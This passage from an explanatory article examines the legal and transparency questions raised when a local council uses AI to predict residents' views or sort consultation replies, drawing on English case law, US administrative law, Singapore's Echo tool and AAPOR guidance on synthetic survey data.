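The legal test is hard to meet. How much to investigate is mainly up to the council, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable council could have thought it knew enough. Huq cites the legal scholar Paul Craig, who suggests stricter review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it is not to check it.

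No court seems to have applied the Tameside duty to a model of public opinion. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, said in a speech that there had been little study of how judicial review might adapt to AI-assisted administration.

She would also have to act fast. English law allows six weeks to challenge a traffic order in court, starting on the day the council makes it. If the council takes a month to send her data, she has about two weeks left to find out what the model did and hire a lawyer.

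### A reply that a program misread

Suppose the council held a consultation on the bus lane. One respondent wrote that she would welcome faster buses but couldn't get to the clinic without the parking bay. The program filed her reply under "supports the lane".

This mistake is much easier to prove, because she has a copy of what she wrote, and any official who compares it with the label can see the error without knowing how the program works. The official can also correct the label immediately and search the other replies for the word "clinic".

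The High Court case *West Dulwich Action Group v London Borough of Lambeth* (2025) shows what happens when a council overlooks what residents told it. The case concerned an experimental low-traffic neighbourhood, which restricts through traffic on residential streets. *Lessons in public consultation*, by the law firm Sharpe Pritchard, recounts residents' complaints about many parts of the process. To reply online, they needed a code printed on the envelope, which people were likely to throw away. At a public event in a library, the council's staff all went to lunch at once because the meeting was getting hostile.

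The judge agreed that parts of the consultation could have been better. But a consultation is unlawfully unfair only if something has gone "clearly and radically wrong" with the process as a whole, and he found that nothing had.

The residents won on a narrower point. They had given the council a 53-page presentation that included accident data for local roads. Officers circulated it, but not to the people who wrote the report recommending the scheme, and the report did not mention it. The judge called this a serious failing and ruled that the council had acted unlawfully. The court later ordered the council to remove the scheme immediately, according to BBC News' *Lambeth LTN to be removed immediately, court rules*.

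The judge was satisfied with how the council had handled an earlier letter from a residents' association, because the council's report identified 12 issues in the letter and responded to all of them. By that standard, the resident would probably lose if the officers' report listed access to the clinic as a concern and answered it, even though the program had put her in the wrong column. She would have a better case if the program had missed the clinic altogether, but she would still have to show that the point was important enough to affect the decision. This is an extrapolation, since no court seems to have ruled on a public body's use of AI to analyse consultation responses.

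A council can avoid the problem by having someone read every reply. The Scottish Government's staff did this when they first used Consult, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). But the UK government adopted the tool partly to cut the work of analysing about 500 consultations a year, which takes people some 75,000 days. Officials who trust the program will be tempted to read fewer replies, and residents whose replies it misreads will then have to find the errors themselves.

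They can do so only if they can see how the council treated their replies. Bot Mutiny reports that, after the vaping consultation, researchers had to make a freedom of information request to learn what the supposed bot responses contained. A real person who ticked the same three boxes as the bots might never have learned that the department had thrown out her response. Before officers write their report, a council could give each respondent a reference number and let her look up the themes assigned to her reply.

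### Can a prediction count as a consultation?

English courts judge consultations by four rules, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case. The authority must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time and conscientiously take the results into account (Local Government Lawyer, *Claimant fails in judicial review over SEND review consultation*).

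Even an accurate prediction of a resident's opinion cannot satisfy these rules, because the resident received no reasons, had no time to think about them and gave no response for the council to consider. For a permanent bus lane, English regulations also require the council to consider the objections it receives, and a resident cannot object through a prediction they know nothing about.

The rules don't apply every time a public body asks people something. Before publishing its disability strategy in 2021, the British government surveyed disabled people and others. A High Court judge treated the survey as a consultation that had broken the rules, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023). The test is whether the authority is proposing a specific decision that is likely to affect people directly. In a later case,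 the court applied this test to one question in a document labelled a consultation. The rules did not cover the question because it only explored how existing arrangements were working, according to HSF Kramer's *Consultation or general information gathering* (2024).

A council could use predictions to narrow ten possible bus routes down to three and then consult residents on those. But if it settled on one route because of the predictions and then consulted residents only for show, it would break the first Gunning principle.

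In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to publish most proposed rules, let interested people submit comments and consider what they say. An agency that overlooks an important point can lose in court. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned response to a concern raised in the comments. Predicted comments couldn't replace this process, because interested people must have the chance to write their own. An agency could still offer a prediction as evidence for its rule. Courts have generally required agencies to disclose the technical studies they rely on, so opponents would have a chance to attack the model in their comments. (The Act does not bind town councils, which follow state and local law.)

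The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that binds the EU, Britain and most other European countries, covers decisions that affect the environment. For large projects such as motorways and power stations, governments must let the public take part early, while all options are open. They must take due account of the outcome and publish their decision with reasons. A simulation might help officials prepare for this, but people could hardly take part in a decision without knowing about it.

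No court seems to have decided whether a predicted opinion can satisfy any of these duties to consult. One likely reason is that no public body is known to have openly tried to replace a required consultation with predicted opinions.

### What governments have actually simulated

eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) says governments are increasingly using AI to anticipate how communities might respond to policies, but it names no agency that does. Official accounts of this use are rare.

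GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes Echo, an app the agency built to test draft government announcements. An official pastes in a draft, and the app generates reactions from personas based on transcripts of real focus groups. In one test, the draft announced a further $2 billion to help employers raise the pay of lower-wage workers over three years. The app generated objections to the cost and paperwork from a small-business owner persona, and a question from a "critical intellectual" persona about what would change once the money ran out.

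In its published account of Echo, GovTech warns that the tool's personas do not represent public opinion. It wants officials to use them to prepare better questions for focus groups, not to hold fewer focus groups. Echo simulates reactions to wording, and nothing in the account suggests that it has replaced a consultation. If a persona misrepresents small-business owners, actual owners can still correct it in the focus group.

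Suppliers have bigger plans. Electric Twin, a British company, claims that its models replicate a population's answers with 96% accuracy and work 100,000 times faster than a survey. In *Permission to go*, an interview with Government Transformation, its co-founder Ben Warner, a former adviser to Boris Johnson, suggests that the energy department could use them to explore policy ideas. But he also describes how hard it is to sell to the British government, so the interview is better evidence of the company's hopes than of what ministries do. The PSC, a consultancy, reports that synthetic scores closely matched the results of real workshops in one of its pilots. The pilot suggests some interest in the method, but the PSC doesn't identify a public decision that relied on it.

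Undisclosed use of simulated results would be hard to detect, because they look much like survey results. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy reports that the news company Axios cited findings about trust in doctors and nurses that turned out to be computer simulations by the company Aaru. A councillor who reads "62% of residents agree" in a briefing could make the same mistake.

### What the council would have to publish

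The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, commissioned a task force on AI in survey research. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) recommend against calling AI-created data a "poll" or "survey". Researchers who use AI to simulate respondents must disclose this, describe any human checks and report how many real people answered. They need not report how many times they ran the model, since a large number of runs is little evidence of quality. The task force's sample notice for a simulated study also includes a warning that synthetic responses have no margin of error.

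Researchers are encouraged but not required to disclose other details, such as the model's version, its instructions and its known biases. If they can't get these details from a supplier, they should say so and explain why.

The table compares the task force's advice with what a council would need to publish for residents to check its claim about the bus lane. The last column gives the nearest equivalent from the Snohomish County assembly.

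| What to publish | Example for the bus lane | AAPOR task force | Snohomish assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | All 10,000 adults, or only those who use the road | Included in its sample notice | County residents |
| Data | Whose answers the model used, when they gave them and on what subjects | Number of human respondents required; training data encouraged | 15,000 letters sent, 40 people selected, 29 at the end |
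| Model version and instructions | Exact version, date and full text of the prompt | Encouraged | Experts heard and material read |
| Validation | Predictions compared with direct answers about the lane | Must describe any human checks, but may choose the method | Members voted for themselves |
| Subgroup errors | Results for disabled people, drivers and bus passengers | Known biases encouraged | Comparison of the panel with the county |
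| Aggregation rule | How predictions became "52% support" | No separate item | 80% of votes to pass |
| Person responsible | A named officer | No separate item | Named organiser; the council decides |

The aggregation rule alone could change the result. Suppose the model gives 5,200 adults each a 60% chance of supporting the lane and the other 4,800 each a 35% chance. Counting each person's most likely answer gives 52% support. Adding up the probabilities gives 3,120 + 1,680 = 4,800 supporters, or 48%. A resident who knew only the model's name and version could not tell which method the council had used.

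Subgroup errors matter most to the woman who needs the parking bay. If the council published separate results for disabled people and the model predicted their answers poorly, she could argue that it was wrong about many of the clinic's patients. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, is developing a suitable test, according to eWEEK. Researchers give the model a group's demographics and earlier answers, have it predict the distribution of the group's answers to a new question, and compare that prediction with the real answers. A council could do the same with a sample of residents, provided it asked about the lane itself and included enough people from each group.

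The task force wrote its recommendations for people who conduct surveys, and a professional code gives a town's residents no power over their council. The checklist is also meant to help readers judge a result, whereas residents need someone to answer for what the council did with it. The council should therefore name an officer who can explain to councillors why she chose the model, what checks she made and what would have changed her advice. She can't pass those questions to the supplier, because the supplier did not decide to remove the parking bay.

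An assembly can be easier to question than a model, even when it leaves a less detailed technical record, because its members can tell a reporter or a councillor why they voted as they did. A model has no members to question, so the council's contract should require the supplier to keep the exact version it used, with its data and instructions, at least until the time for a legal challenge has passed.
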